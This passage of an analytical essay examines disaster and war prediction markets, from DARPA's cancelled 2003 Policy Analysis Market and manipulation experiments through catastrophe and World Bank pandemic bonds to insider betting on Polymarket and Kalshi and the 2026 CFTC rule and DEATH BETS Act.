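Porter got the opposite result in the 2011 study with Cary Deck and Shengle Lin, which they designed to favour the manipulator. Eight traders each had 300 units of money and a hint that was right two times in three. One manipulator had 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market, and knew the answer. The researchers paid the manipulator only according to how wrongly a group of onlookers bet after watching the market.

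Without manipulators, average prices had a correlation of 0.69 with the best estimate possible from the traders' combined hints. With manipulators, the correlation was 0.02, so prices carried no useful information. Onlookers new to the experiments did worse than if they had guessed at random. The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds, so losses would not have driven them out. They took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the offers to buy and sell, and the onlookers who earned the most paid attention to the offers and ignored the prices.

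Neither set of experiments shows what would have happened in 2003. In the 2006 study, manipulators lost money on bad trades like everyone else, and the other traders knew their aim. A terrorist group might not care about losing money and would hide its aim, as in the 2011 study. But that study ran only one session for each version of the market. Its rounds lasted three minutes and traders could not improve on the hints they were given, so Hanson and Oprea's mechanism could not work. In the planned trial with 100 testers, a terrorist with one account would have held about 1% of the traders' money.

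Evidence from real markets suggests that the effects of small price manipulations last longer than economists used to think. For *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi chose 817 questions on Manifold, a site where people trade in its own currency. They included only markets whose price they could move by 5 percentage points for 200 units of that currency or less, then worth $2 in donations to charity. They raised some prices by 5 points, lowered others by 5 and left the rest alone. The gap between the raised and lowered groups started at 10 points and was still 7.5 after a week and 5.6 after 60 days. Markets recovered faster if they had more traders or if their question also appeared on another forecasting site. A market on Middle Eastern politics with 100 testers and no other source of probabilities would have been one of the easier ones to manipulate.

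Suspicion of manipulation can also do damage on its own. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers who suspected manipulation relied too little on the price and made worse decisions, even when nobody had tampered with it. An intelligence official who had heard Wyden's speech would have had the same reason to ignore the market.

### Whether anyone would know, and who else would find out

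Joseph Stiglitz, who won the 2001 Nobel Prize for work on markets with unequal information, drew on that work when he attacked the plan in a newspaper article, *Terrorism* (Stiglitz, 2003). He explained that a futures price predicts well when many people each know a little, as farmers do about their own crops and voters do about how they and their friends will vote. He doubted that knowledge of terrorist plots is spread this way. If the project's selected traders did have such knowledge, he asked, "shouldn't these people be investigated rather than rewarded?"

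Stiglitz also argued that anonymous trading in a small market invites manipulation, but that without anonymity, anyone who knows about a plot will be afraid to trade on it. He added that wealthy and sophisticated traders could insure themselves against terrorism while other Americans stayed exposed.

His complaint about insurance doesn't fit the plan, because nobody can protect a fortune with bets of a few tens of dollars. His doubts about what traders would know don't fit most of it either, since many people know something about growth in Egypt or unrest in Iran. They apply much better to a market in specific attacks, which is what he thought he was criticizing. He also asked why private firms had not created such a market if it was a good idea. TradeSports had offered a small version, with contracts on the government's threat level, but according to a reader's comment on Econlib (2005)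 it had dropped them by March of that year.

Hanson's later paper, *Designing Real Terrorism Futures*, takes up this harder case, a market in specific attacks. Peter (2005) summarises the argument in *Terrorism Futures*, a post on the blog Bayesian Investor. Hanson thinks that traders could know something useful about terrorists' likely methods and targets without knowing of any plot. Prices might only need to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk. That difference matters because an attack that would cause $1 billion of damage has an expected loss of $1 million at the higher risk and $1,000 at the lower.

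At such low prices, though, false alarms are cheap. Suppose the market maker's b is $10,000 for each target. An enemy who wants guards at the wrong bridge can raise its price from one in a million to one in a thousand, at a cost of about $10 if no attack comes. A sceptic who pushes the price back down wins the same $10, but loses about $69,000 if the bridge is attacked. Few people would take that bet to correct a price. Hiding a real target is much more expensive, because terrorists who pushed its price down by the same amount would lose the $69,000 when they struck. Officials could therefore trust low prices more than high ones, but a warning system needs high prices that people can trust.

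A correct warning can also defeat itself, as Tether recognised when he cancelled the market. *Roll the bones* (2003), a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, gives the example of a rising price on an attack on the Brooklyn Bridge. Suppose officials act once the price passes 20 cents, and then stop nine attacks out of ten. A trader who is certain of the plot expects the contract to pay only one time in ten, so he won't bid above 10 cents. But at 10 cents officials do nothing, the attack goes ahead and the contract is worth almost a dollar. No price therefore matches what the contract is worth. The exchange could get round this by also paying out on attacks that officials prevent, but traders would then have to rely on officials to announce every plot they stopped, and agencies often keep these secret.

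Terrorists could also read the prices and switch to a target that the prices suggested was safe. Hanson proposed hiding some prices for a time. Peter points out that the exchange would then also have to delay showing traders their gains and losses, which would put many of them off trading. Hanson also suggested reducing anonymity to discourage people from profiting from attacks they caused. Peter thinks the US government would allow only about that much anonymity anyway. He also doubts that officials would act on the prices, because politicians spend much of the money labelled as counter-terrorism on local favours.

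Overall, Stiglitz's objection is weak against the market DARPA planned but strong against the one Hanson defended later. Traders may well know which kinds of target attract terrorists, but intelligence analysts can work that out without a market. The few people who know of a plot are mostly its members, who have good reasons not to trade.

### Hanson's study of the press

Hanson also tried to show that the critics were badly informed. For a 2005 working paper, *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*, independent raters scored 396 pieces of media coverage on a seven-point scale from least to most favourable. Caplan summarised the results on Econlib. Six features went with a more favourable view:

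- the piece mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge of the project
- it appeared longer after the uproar
- it was longer
- it was news, not opinion
- the publication was more prestigious
- the publication came out less often

Hanson and Caplan concluded that better-informed journalists liked the market more. Hanson added that public policy was still following uninformed opinion.

The study is decent evidence that the first reports were hasty, and they did contain errors, such as the claim that traders could bet on single attacks. It is weaker evidence that knowledge changed minds. The people with first-hand knowledge were mostly the designers and their sponsors, so an article that quoted them would tend to give their side. Coverage may also have become more favorable because the outraged critics lost interest once the market was cancelled, leaving the subject to economists and other enthusiasts.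 One of Caplan's readers suggested that it also takes time to think up a justification for a bad idea.

Even if informed people approved, this would not answer Wyden's moral objection. Better information can correct a moral judgement that rests on a factual mistake. Someone who opposed the market only because they thought terrorists would grow rich from it should have changed their mind on learning about the limit on bets. But someone who thinks a government should not offer bets on how many people terrorists will kill would have found such a contract in the full plan. Hanson's raters measured how favourable each article was, without separating these two kinds of reader.

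### What a different design would change

Design changes can address most of the practical objections, but each change removes some of the information or interest the market needs.

| Change | What it helps with | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cap stakes at tens of dollars | Nobody gains much by causing an attack | Traders have little reason to do research |
| Check who the traders are | Attackers and manipulators risk exposure | People with incriminating knowledge stay away |
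| Use broad outcomes in place of single attacks | Terrorists can't see which targets the market considers safe | Officials can't see which targets to guard |
| Admit only government staff | The public can't profit, and outsiders can't manipulate the price | The market has fewer traders and less outside knowledge |
| Replace cash with points | Nobody earns money from a death | The operator needs people who enjoy forecasting for its own sake |

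A closed market that used points instead of money and asked broad questions would avoid most of the senators' complaints. It would also be much like an ordinary forecasting exercise for analysts, and it would give little warning of any particular attack, because no market design can supply information that only the plotters have.

These changes weaken the moral objection but don't remove it. In any disaster contract, someone scores better because people died. If a sponsor shrinks the reward to a few points on a leaderboard, many people will see it as no worse than an analyst earning credit for a grim but accurate report. Others will still object that a government is keeping score on deaths, and the sponsor will have to persuade them that the forecasts are worth it.

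## Insurance, catastrophe bonds and the World Bank's pandemic bonds

Hardly anyone now objects to life insurance, which pays out when somebody dies. It became respectable only after an Act of Parliament in Britain and decades of argument in the United States. Insurers and governments have since applied the idea to hurricanes, earthquakes and epidemics by selling bonds whose buyers lose money if the disaster happens.

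### Insurable interest

In eighteenth-century London, a person could insure the life of a politician he had never met and collect when the politician died. Such a policy was a bet, much like a modern event contract on a named person's death. Parliament outlawed these bets in the *Life Assurance Act 1774*, complaining in the preamble of "a mischievous kind of gaming".

Under the Act, the buyer must have an insurable interest, meaning a financial stake in the person staying alive. The policy must name whoever benefits, and nobody may recover more than the value of their interest. If a customer owes a merchant £500, the merchant may insure the customer's life for £500. The payment would only replace the lost debt, so the merchant has no financial reason to want the customer dead. A stranger with the same policy would gain nearly the whole £500. The rule also covers "any other event or events",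 although the Act exempts ships and goods.

Insurable interest reduces the temptation to cause a death but does not always remove it. *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (Alloway, 2020) describes a British slave ship whose crew, short of food and water, threw 142 West Africans overboard. The insurers would pay £30 for each person lost as "cargo" and nothing for anyone who starved. The owners had a financial interest in the captives, but once the captives were close to starving, the insurance payment was worth more to the owners than the captives' lives. A court ordered the insurers to pay, but the decision was reversed on appeal.

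### How American life insurance lost its taboo

Americans in the early nineteenth century mostly refused to buy life insurance, according to Reason's *When Buying Life Insurance Was Deemed Immoral*, even though insurers had avoided scandal and bankruptcy and clergymen such as the celebrity preacher Henry Ward Beecher endorsed it. One typical critic accused insurers of "turning a very solemn thing into a mere commercial transaction". Some religious people thought a family should rely on God's providence, and others feared that policies would encourage murder.

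The sociologist Viviana Zelizer traced the change in attitudes to life insurance in *Human values and the market* (1978) and *Morals and Markets* (1979). Many people at first thought it profane to put a cash value on a man's life, and they accepted the practice only late in the nineteenth century. In Zelizer's account, they still regarded death as sacred. The money took on some of death's solemnity, and buying a policy became part of the ritual with which families faced it. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, *Morals and Markets* attributes the change to shifting American attitudes to death, money, family and personal legacy.

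If Zelizer is right, showing that a product works will not remove a taboo, because life insurers had already shown that theirs worked and still needed buyers to see the payment as provision for a widow and children. A market on deaths has no obvious equivalent beneficiary. Someone in danger could buy "yes" contracts as protection, but most traders would suffer no loss from the event itself.

### How a catastrophe bond works

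An insurer with too many houses on one stretch of coast could go bankrupt after a single hurricane. A catastrophe bond passes part of that risk to investors:

1. The insurer, known as the sponsor, arranges for a separate company to sell bonds to investors, for example $100 million of bonds lasting three years.
2. The company puts the $100 million in safe assets. Investors receive the income from those assets plus an extra payment, the spread, which the sponsor funds as its insurance premium.
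3. If no qualifying disaster happens, investors get their principal back at the end.
4. If a disaster meets the conditions written into the bond, known as the trigger, the sponsor receives some or all of the principal and the investors lose it.

Most triggers depend on the sponsor's own losses. A few are parametric, meaning they depend on a measurement such as wind speed or air pressure. In 2024 the World Bank sold a $150 million parametric bond to protect Jamaica, and Hurricane Melissa struck the island in October 2025. The World Bank (2025) announced on 7 November that the storm's central pressure and path had met the conditions for a full payout. Business Insurance's *Jamaica to receive full $150 million cat bond payout* reports that there were fifteen investors and that the money was due by 1 December. In May 2026 the Bank sold a replacement that covers Jamaica for $200 million over four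 hurricane seasons. The World Bank (2026) reports that investors wanted more than it first offered.

The spread gives a probability, much as the price of an event contract does. The *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) from Artemis, a trade news site, puts the average spread on new bonds that quarter at 6.63%. Suppose a one-year bond pays this spread and loses all its principal if the disaster happens. An investor with $100 in the bond earns an extra $6.63 and loses $100 with probability p. She breaks even when 100p = 6.63, so the spread implies a chance of about 6.6%.

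The risk modellers' estimate was less than half of that, about 2.9%. This is the expected loss, the share of principal that their models predict investors will lose in an average year. The average spread was 3.74 percentage points higher, so investors were collecting 2.3 times what they should expect to lose. They want the extra because they can lose everything at once. The ratio of spread to expected loss also changes with the supply of investors' money. It was 4.8 in the second quarter of 2023, when the same 2.9% risk would have paid a spread of about 14%. For some bonds with an expected loss below 1%, the ratio is more than 10, so reading the spread as a probability can make a 0.5% chance of disaster look like 5%.

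Catastrophe bond spreads therefore overstate the chance of rare disasters, as low-priced event contracts tend to. This does the market little harm, because sponsors are buying protection and do not need the spread to forecast well. The market passed $66 billion for the first time in November 2026 (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026*).

### Why few people object

The table compares these contracts with the Pentagon's cancelled market.

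| | Life insurance | Catastrophe bond | Policy Analysis Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Replace lost income | Pay for damage | Forecast events for officials |
| Who gains when the disaster happens | The family | The insurer or government facing the bill | Traders who bet on it |
| Language | Duty and family protection | "Named storm", "expected loss" | Profit, with an assassination as an example |
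| Who puts up the money | Ordinary households | Investment funds and reinsurers | Anyone with a username and a deposit |

Ordinary households buy life insurance, so public acceptance cannot depend on having only professional buyers. Professional buyers probably do help catastrophe bonds, though, by keeping them out of public view. Artemis has a chart that lists terrorism among the risks that bonds covered in the first half of 2026, but few people outside the industry will see it.

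Where the money goes probably matters more. Investors in a catastrophe bond profit if no disaster happens, and their losses pay for repairs if one does. Many traders in a prediction market also bet that a disaster won't happen, but their losses go to other traders.

### The pandemic bonds of 2017

The World Bank's pandemic bonds had all the features that make catastrophe bonds acceptable. Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president and a doctor, wanted a faster source of money after an Ebola epidemic killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa and donors were slow to respond. The Bank worked with the reinsurers Swiss Re and Munich Re on the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which would insure the world's poorest countries. Donor governments, mainly Germany and Japan, would pay the premiums.

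The World Bank sold $320 million of bonds in two classes on 28 June 2017 (World Bank, 2017). It arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps, private contracts with much the same effect. The bonds paid a spread over Libor, then the standard rate for lending between banks. Artemis published the modelled losses.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Influenza, coronaviruses | Ebola and its relatives, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
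| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Spread over Libor | 6.50% | 11.10% |
| Modelled expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Largest possible loss from a coronavirus | One-sixth | Everything |

Investors wanted to buy far more bonds than the Bank was selling. Specialist catastrophe funds took 62% of Class A, and pension funds took 42% of Class B. The prospectus was 386 pages long, but the Bank used more vivid language in public. It said in its press release that the scheme could "save millions of lives", and Kim later told an audience that cash would go out "with the first case" of Ebola.

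The trigger made that impossible. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) sets out the conditions for a coronavirus payout:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began
- the rolling total of cases was at least 250, and more than 20% of all cases were confirmed
- at least 250 people had died in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank
- at least two countries had 20 or more deaths each
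- cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially, according to the modelling firm AIR Worldwide

Strict conditions kept the scheme from paying for outbreaks that soon died out. They also made the insurance cheaper, because a trigger that released money at the first cases would have gone off far more often and investors would have charged much more. Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked at the Bank for more than thirty years, told Alloway that the triggers "had to be late" to make a payout less likely.

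### Ebola and Covid-19

The scheme's first test was an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which had killed about 1,700 people by July 2019. The bonds could pay $45 million for Ebola after 250 deaths, but only if at least 20 of them were in a second country. Neighbouring Uganda had recorded only a few, so investors kept their principal and their interest. Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In on Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out* reported that summer that bondholders were collecting "rich interest payments" as the deaths mounted. Jonas called the scheme a good deal for investors and a bad one for global health.

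The scheme did help Congo through a separate fund of donors' cash, which a committee could release at its discretion. The fund paid $61.4 million towards this outbreak and an earlier one. Critics rarely distinguished it from the bonds, but its payments support their criticism, since only the part of the scheme without investors worked quickly.

The Bank dated the start of the Covid-19 outbreak to 31 December 2019. Freethink's *Why aren't the World Bank's pandemic bonds helping fight COVID-19?* puts the twentieth death in China on 23 January and the twentieth in a second country on 27 February. The 12 weeks ended on 24 March. Cases first met the growth condition on 31 March, but AIR needed two weeks of data to confirm this and reported on 16 April. By then the virus had killed almost 150,000 people worldwide.

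On 27 April the scheme's committee divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020) says payments did not begin until mid-May. All the money had arrived by the end of September.

Investors and reinsurers together paid out about $89 million more than the $107.2 million they had received in premiums from the donors. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, defended the scheme by pointing out that the payout exceeded the public money spent. Class B holders lost their whole investment. Class A holders lost a sixth of theirs, but had already earned slightly more than that from three years of spread at 6.5%. The complaint that investors were getting rich was fair in 2019 but mostly wrong by May 2020, when many more people were hearing it.

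### Why there was no second round

The slow payout drew the most damaging criticism. Jonas said the scheme "waits for people to die", a phrase The Guardian used in a headline. Ritchie and Plant, writing for the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, illustrated the effect of delay with World Health Organization figures for Ebola in 2014. The WHO had put the cost of an effective response at $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that, a roughly hundredfold rise in about the time the bonds took to pay.

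Ritchie and Plant also doubted that the Bank needed insurance at all. It was spending about $36 million a year to insure a sum it could easily borrow, and its lending had changed by more than that sum in eight of the previous nine years. The former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers compared the scheme to "me insuring my toaster". This objection would apply however quickly the bonds paid out.

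Defenders replied that the Bank should repair the scheme. Gunther Kraut of Munich Re thought the premiums were reasonable for a new kind of risk. Artemis suggested that the Bank had explained the bonds poorly and complained that some of the loudest critics had misdescribed the payout trigger. Ritchie and Plant, who opposed renewing the bonds, agreed that it was wrong to say a payout depended on the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic.

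The Bank has not said why it dropped the plan for a second round of bonds. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the late payouts as the most plausible reason. The dates partly support this explanation. In April 2019, with the Ebola outbreak under way and the bonds unpaid, the Bank was still looking for a firm to model a second round. By July 2020 it had "no plans for a PEF 2.0". Cost may also have mattered, because investors who had just lost money to a coronavirus would have charged more to cover another. One buyer, Plenum Investments, told Alloway that it would probably have bought new bonds that excluded Covid-19, but a scheme without that cover would have been hard to defend in 2020.

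Jamaica's experience supports the explanation based on delay. The World Bank sold a bond like its pandemic bonds to similar investors, who also earned interest until the disaster came. But a hurricane's air pressure is known within hours, so the public never spent months watching investors collect interest while victims waited. The comparison is not exact, since Jamaica's government also needed insurance more than the World Bank did.

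When a bond's trigger is slow, investors profit from the delay between the disaster and the official finding that it has happened. The bond's hedging purpose and deserving beneficiary do little to protect them from criticism during that time, and may even make the criticism worse, because everyone can see who ought to have the money. The World Bank let its pandemic bonds expire in July 2020, though no legislature had banned them, and announced in one line on its website that it would not replace them.

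## War and death contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi

The Pentagon dropped its Middle East market in 2003 before anyone had placed a bet. Polymarket and Kalshi have since let people bet real money on air strikes, ceasefires and the fall of governments, for years with little interference. Their regulator, the CFTC, had been able to ban such contracts since 2010, but it and the Senate acted only in 2026, after several traders appeared to have used military secrets to place bets.

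### The 2010 provision

Until 2000, an exchange needed the CFTC's approval for each new futures contract and had to show that the contract was not contrary to the public interest. Congress then abolished both requirements, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* explains. An exchange could now certify that its own contract was legal and list it the next business day. In 2010, Congress restored a little of the old control in the Dodd-Frank Act. The CFTC may now ban an event contract that it determines is contrary to the public interest, if the contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or an activity that breaks federal or state law.

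The provision may have been a response to the Pentagon's market, but no document connects the two. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) finds only one discussion of the provision in the legislative record, a short exchange on the Senate floor in July 2010. Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, told Dianne Feinstein that it would prevent markets that "allow citizens to profit from devastating events". Most of her examples were sporting events such as the Super Bowl, and the CFTC's account of the exchange does not mention 2003. A connection is still plausible, because senators spent two days in 2003 denouncing bets on terrorism and assassination.

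In 2011 the CFTC adopted a rule that went further than the law by prohibiting any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" the five activities, without defining them. The law firm Cahill (2026) describes this as a flat ban without the public-interest analysis the law appears to require. In practice the CFTC has reviewed contracts one at a time under the rule and has banned them only twice, in 2012 and 2023. Both cases concerned elections, and a court overturned the second ban.

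The agency therefore never used its power against a war, terrorism or assassination contract, though the rule may have discouraged some exchanges from listing them. CFTC staff let PredictIt, a small research exchange, operate on condition that it avoided all three subjects. In January 2022 the CFTC fined Polymarket $1.4 million for running an unregistered exchange. Polymarket then blocked Americans from its main site and kept operating abroad.

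### Betting on secrets

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that a Polymarket trader made more than $400,000 by betting before the raid that Maduro would lose power. Anyone could have guessed that Washington wanted Maduro gone, but only people close to the operation could have known the date. In April federal prosecutors charged a special forces soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information to place the bet. He pleaded not guilty, according to ABC News' *Survival is at stake* (2026).

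Well-timed bets also preceded several events in Iran. *Insider bets on Venezuela and other military action* (Oyer, 2026) reports that more than a dozen accounts won over $600,000 in June 2025 by betting on a surprise attack on Iran hours before it happened. In April 2026 seven accounts made $1.4 million by betting that a ceasefire was hours away.

The American and Israeli air strikes of 28 February 2026 came between those two episodes. Polymarket had offered contracts on the exact day the strikes would begin. In *Why prediction markets should, but won't, be outlawed*, the gambling-law writer I. Nelson Rose says that one or more insiders placed $529 million in winning trades on them. That figure is almost certainly far too high. Rose points out that someone has to put up the other 90 cents for a ten-cent bet, and he doubts that gamblers would have staked more than $400 million on peace at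 those odds. He concludes that the exchanges' own market makers must have taken the other side. A simpler explanation is that $529 million was the total of all trades on the question, both winning and losing.

A study of suspicious accounts supports the lower reading. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, searched all Polymarket contracts settled by 5 May 2026 for bets of at least $2,500 at odds of 35% or less. It identified 566 accounts that typically opened, placed such a bet, cashed out and disappeared. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 152 of them bet on military contracts, won 97.2% of the time on average and made about $8 million in all. That averages roughly $53,000 per account, and the total is about a sixty-sixth of Rose's figure.

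The win rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how the researchers chose the accounts. Suppose every account made a single bet at 35 cents and the price was fair. Luck alone would produce 148 winners from about 420 accounts, and the other 270 or so would lose. If cashing out was one of the signs the researchers looked for, they would have left out most of those losers. Without a count of similar accounts that lost, the number of winners can't prove inside knowledge. The timing of the bets is harder to attribute to luck, because a lucky guess about a secret operation is as likely to come a month early as a few hours before.

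These trades may also reveal secrets. Every Polymarket trade is visible on a public blockchain, and other traders watch for large bets from new accounts. Landymore describes one such bet on American action in Iran, placed hours before the bombing, which two copycats followed with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. An Iranian intelligence officer could have seen the first bet too. In 2003 Senator Wyden worried that terrorists would use the Pentagon's market to mislead American officials. On Polymarket, the danger so far has mostly been that people on the American side could warn an enemy through their bets.

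Exchanges and officials have started to look for insiders. Kalshi told ABC News that it opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026. Its staff compare customers' names with lists of paid campaign workers and search social media and employment records. This works better for elections than for commando raids, because armies don't publish lists of who is on a mission. In March the White House warned its staff not to bet on confidential information. Prosecutors have also pursued insiders outside the military. In May they charged a Google employee with making more than $1 million from Polymarket bets on what people were searching for. A separate CFTC rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

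### Khamenei and the words "leave office"

Kalshi offered a contract on whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would leave office before 1 March 2026. Khamenei was 86 and held the post for life, so death was one of the most likely ways for him to leave it. Kalshi says its rules did not count death as leaving office. Strikes killed him on 28 February, the last day of the contract.

Kalshi refunded the stakes of people who had bet on "yes" but refused to pay out their winnings. Their class action claims $54 million, according to Rose, and alleges that Kalshi kept taking bets that day while news of the strikes was spreading. Planners of the attack would have known in advance that Khamenei was a target, but anyone following the news that day could trade on it.

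TradeSports had faced the same question about Yasser Arafat in 2004 and decided that death would count. Kalshi had reasons to decide the other way. Paying out would have rewarded people for a targeted killing, and the 2011 rule prohibited contracts on assassination. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote that February, "We don't list markets directly tied to death."

The exclusion, meant to keep the contract respectable, also made its price less informative as a forecast. Buyers who knew the rule were betting on a resignation or a coup, while those who had read only the title were also betting on Khamenei's death. Nobody could tell from the price how much each group had influenced it.

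### A bet on a rocket

When the Senate debated prediction markets in November 2026, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, objected to people betting on astronauts' lives. He cited a Polymarket contract on whether NASA's Artemis II, a flight around the Moon with four astronauts aboard, would explode. Engineers on the project may have had a better idea of the odds than the public, but only a saboteur could have known the outcome in advance. Schiff also mentioned a contract on whether Russian forces would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad.

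### The CFTC's new rule

On 10 June 2026 the CFTC proposed a replacement for its 2011 rule. The new rule would allow nearly all sports contracts, but the agency argues against contracts on war, terrorism and assassination. It says the harm to national security, the leaks and the bad incentives "overwhelm any potential informational utility" of such contracts. According to PYMNTS's *CFTC Looks to Curb War-Related Prediction Market Bets* (2026), the CFTC thinks it wrong to profit from a possible assassination and fears that some traders might act to bring about the event they had bet on.

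The agency also argues that people who know about an attack have a duty to report it. In its example, a private terrorism expert who finds messages about an assassination plot should call the authorities instead of buying contracts. Stiglitz made a similar point in 2003, and it is hard to dispute for someone who knows about a plot. It applies less to people whose suspicions are too vague to interest the police, and those are the people whose knowledge a market might usefully collect.

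The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The rule does not prohibit whole categories of contracts. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the CFTC will weigh each contract's value for forecasting and hedging against the risks of manipulation, disputed settlement and misuse of confidential information. The CFTC expects contracts that settle directly on war, terrorism or assassination to fail this review in the overwhelming majority of cases.

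The procedure has a deadline for each step:

1. The agency opens its review within 10 days of a contract's listing.
2. It sends the exchange its concerns in writing by day 15, and the exchange can propose changes by day 30.
3. Staff may recommend a decision by day 60, and the exchange can respond by day 70.
4. The Commission can issue an order by day 90, and if it doesn't, the contract may stay listed.

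Many war contracts settle within a week, so one could open, trade and pay out before the Commission reached a decision, unless the exchange suspended it. A first ban would probably deter exchanges from listing similar contracts, but a future Commission that favored such markets could let the 90 days run out.

### The DEATH BETS Act

The Senate's bill leaves the regulator no such choice. Its full name is the Discouraging Exploitative Assassination, Tragedy, and Harm Betting in Event Trading Systems Act, and Schiff wrote it with John Curtis, a Utah Republican. The Senate took it out of the Agriculture Committee by unanimous consent and passed it by voice vote on 19 November 2026, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act* (2026). It was the first bill aimed at prediction markets to pass either chamber.

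| | CFTC rule of December 2026 | DEATH BETS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, unlawful activity | Terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations, any individual's death |
| Method | The CFTC reviews contracts and may ban them | Exchanges may not list them at all |
| Indirect wording | Applies if settlement depends on one of the listed activities | Also applies if the outcome should depend mainly on a death, even if the contract doesn't mention one |
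| Who must obey | Exchanges and clearinghouses registered with the CFTC | The same |
| Status | Takes effect 60 days after official publication | Still needs the House and the president |

Neither measure fits the scandals well. The Maduro contract might have stayed legal under both if it was only about whether he would lose power, because it would then have mentioned no military operation and not depended mainly on his death. Prosecutors charged the soldier with misusing classified information under existing law. The CFTC's list does not cover the Artemis II contract. The bill may not cover it either, because a rocket can explode without killing its crew if their escape system works.

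The bill would probably ban contracts like the one on whether Khamenei would leave office "for any reason", because death is the most likely reason for an 86-year-old ruler to leave. An exchange could make such a contract legal by excluding death, but the same exclusion left Kalshi's customers unpaid.

The bill's limit to registered exchanges matters more. An exchange must register with the CFTC to sell event contracts to the American public, so the bill would cover Kalshi and any exchange that Polymarket runs under American supervision. It would not cover a site that operates abroad and keeps Americans out. A soldier could still try to bet on a raid through such a site, and foreign intelligence agencies could still see its prices.

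No House vote had been reported by early December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then has to start again. In May French Hill, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, said that existing rules and regulators were enough, and Oyer thought his resistance carried extra weight because of the agencies his committee oversees. But Democrats won control of both chambers in November's elections, so if the House does not vote in time, Schiff and Curtis have a good chance of passing the same text in 2027.

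### Useful monitoring, no detection

The companies defend war contracts as a source of information. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, called them a "complicated question" at a conference in March but said they had value. The most careful test of that claim is by Dan Schwarz in the magazine Asterisk (2026). Schwarz built Google's current internal prediction market and now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting.

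Schwarz started with about 194,000 markets that Kalshi and Polymarket had run between 1 January 2024 and 8 March 2026. He removed those on subjects he considered useless for decisions, such as sports, cryptocurrency prices and celebrities, which left 13,500. He used his company's tools to sort the rest by the kind of benefit they might bring, adjusting the criteria until he was satisfied. The final set had 6,797 potentially useful markets.

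The largest group, 2,821 markets with $3.8 billion traded, covered risks that someone might want to monitor, such as a Pakistani strike on India, a measles outbreak or a bank failure. Half had more than $82,000 in trades. Geopolitics was the biggest subject, and 199 markets on conflicts settled daily or weekly, so together they tracked escalation almost as it happened.

This was the one kind of market for which Schwarz found both plenty of traders and people who wanted the forecasts. He names energy traders and shipping companies as the clearest beneficiaries during the 2026 Iran war, since oil futures cannot show the risk on a particular route. Reuters, Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal have all quoted the prices, but he gives no example of a shipping company changing a decision because of them. He also judged which markets were "useful" by their subject, which shows what a market could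 be good for but not whether anybody acted on it.

Schwarz found no story that journalists had learned of from a market. A crisis has to be in the news before enough people will bet on it, so he thinks the markets monitor risks but don't detect them. Disasters that get less attention attract few traders. Kalshi opened in July 2021 with weekly contracts on Covid-19 cases and vaccinations, which averaged about $8,000 each. A contract on whether Germany would have more than 35,000 cases in the last week of December traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived, and Germany did pass that number. No hospital system or health agency seems to have used the forecasts.

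Heavy trading doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Schwarz found that markets with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but he found no significant link among shorter ones, which made up about three-quarters of his sample. That weakens the case for short-term contracts, such as those on whether a strike will come by Friday, which attract much of the excitement.

Defenders of these markets can point to one success. In June 2025 President Trump said he was considering a strike on Iran's nuclear programme, and many Middle East experts dismissed the idea. Schwarz, citing the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, says prediction markets put the chance of a strike that week at 58%. Seven B-2 bombers were already on their way. Because the strike happened, the 58% forecast has a Brier score of 0.18 (lower is better), against 0.81 for an expert who said 10%.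 But one event can't show that markets generally beat experts, and 58% is not much above a coin toss.

It is also unclear where the 58% came from. If traders reached it by reading the same news as the experts and judging it better, it counts in favour of public markets. But in June 2025, Oyer's dozen accounts placed suspiciously timed bets on an attack. If traders like these helped push up the price, it partly reflected classified information, which officials can get from their own colleagues. Banning insiders would then make the market more respectable but less accurate.

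### Why they outlasted the Pentagon's market

The Pentagon's market depended on continued government support, and a deputy secretary could cancel it in a morning. A private exchange can list a contract the next business day, and the contract keeps trading until a regulator completes a proceeding or both chambers of Congress pass a law.

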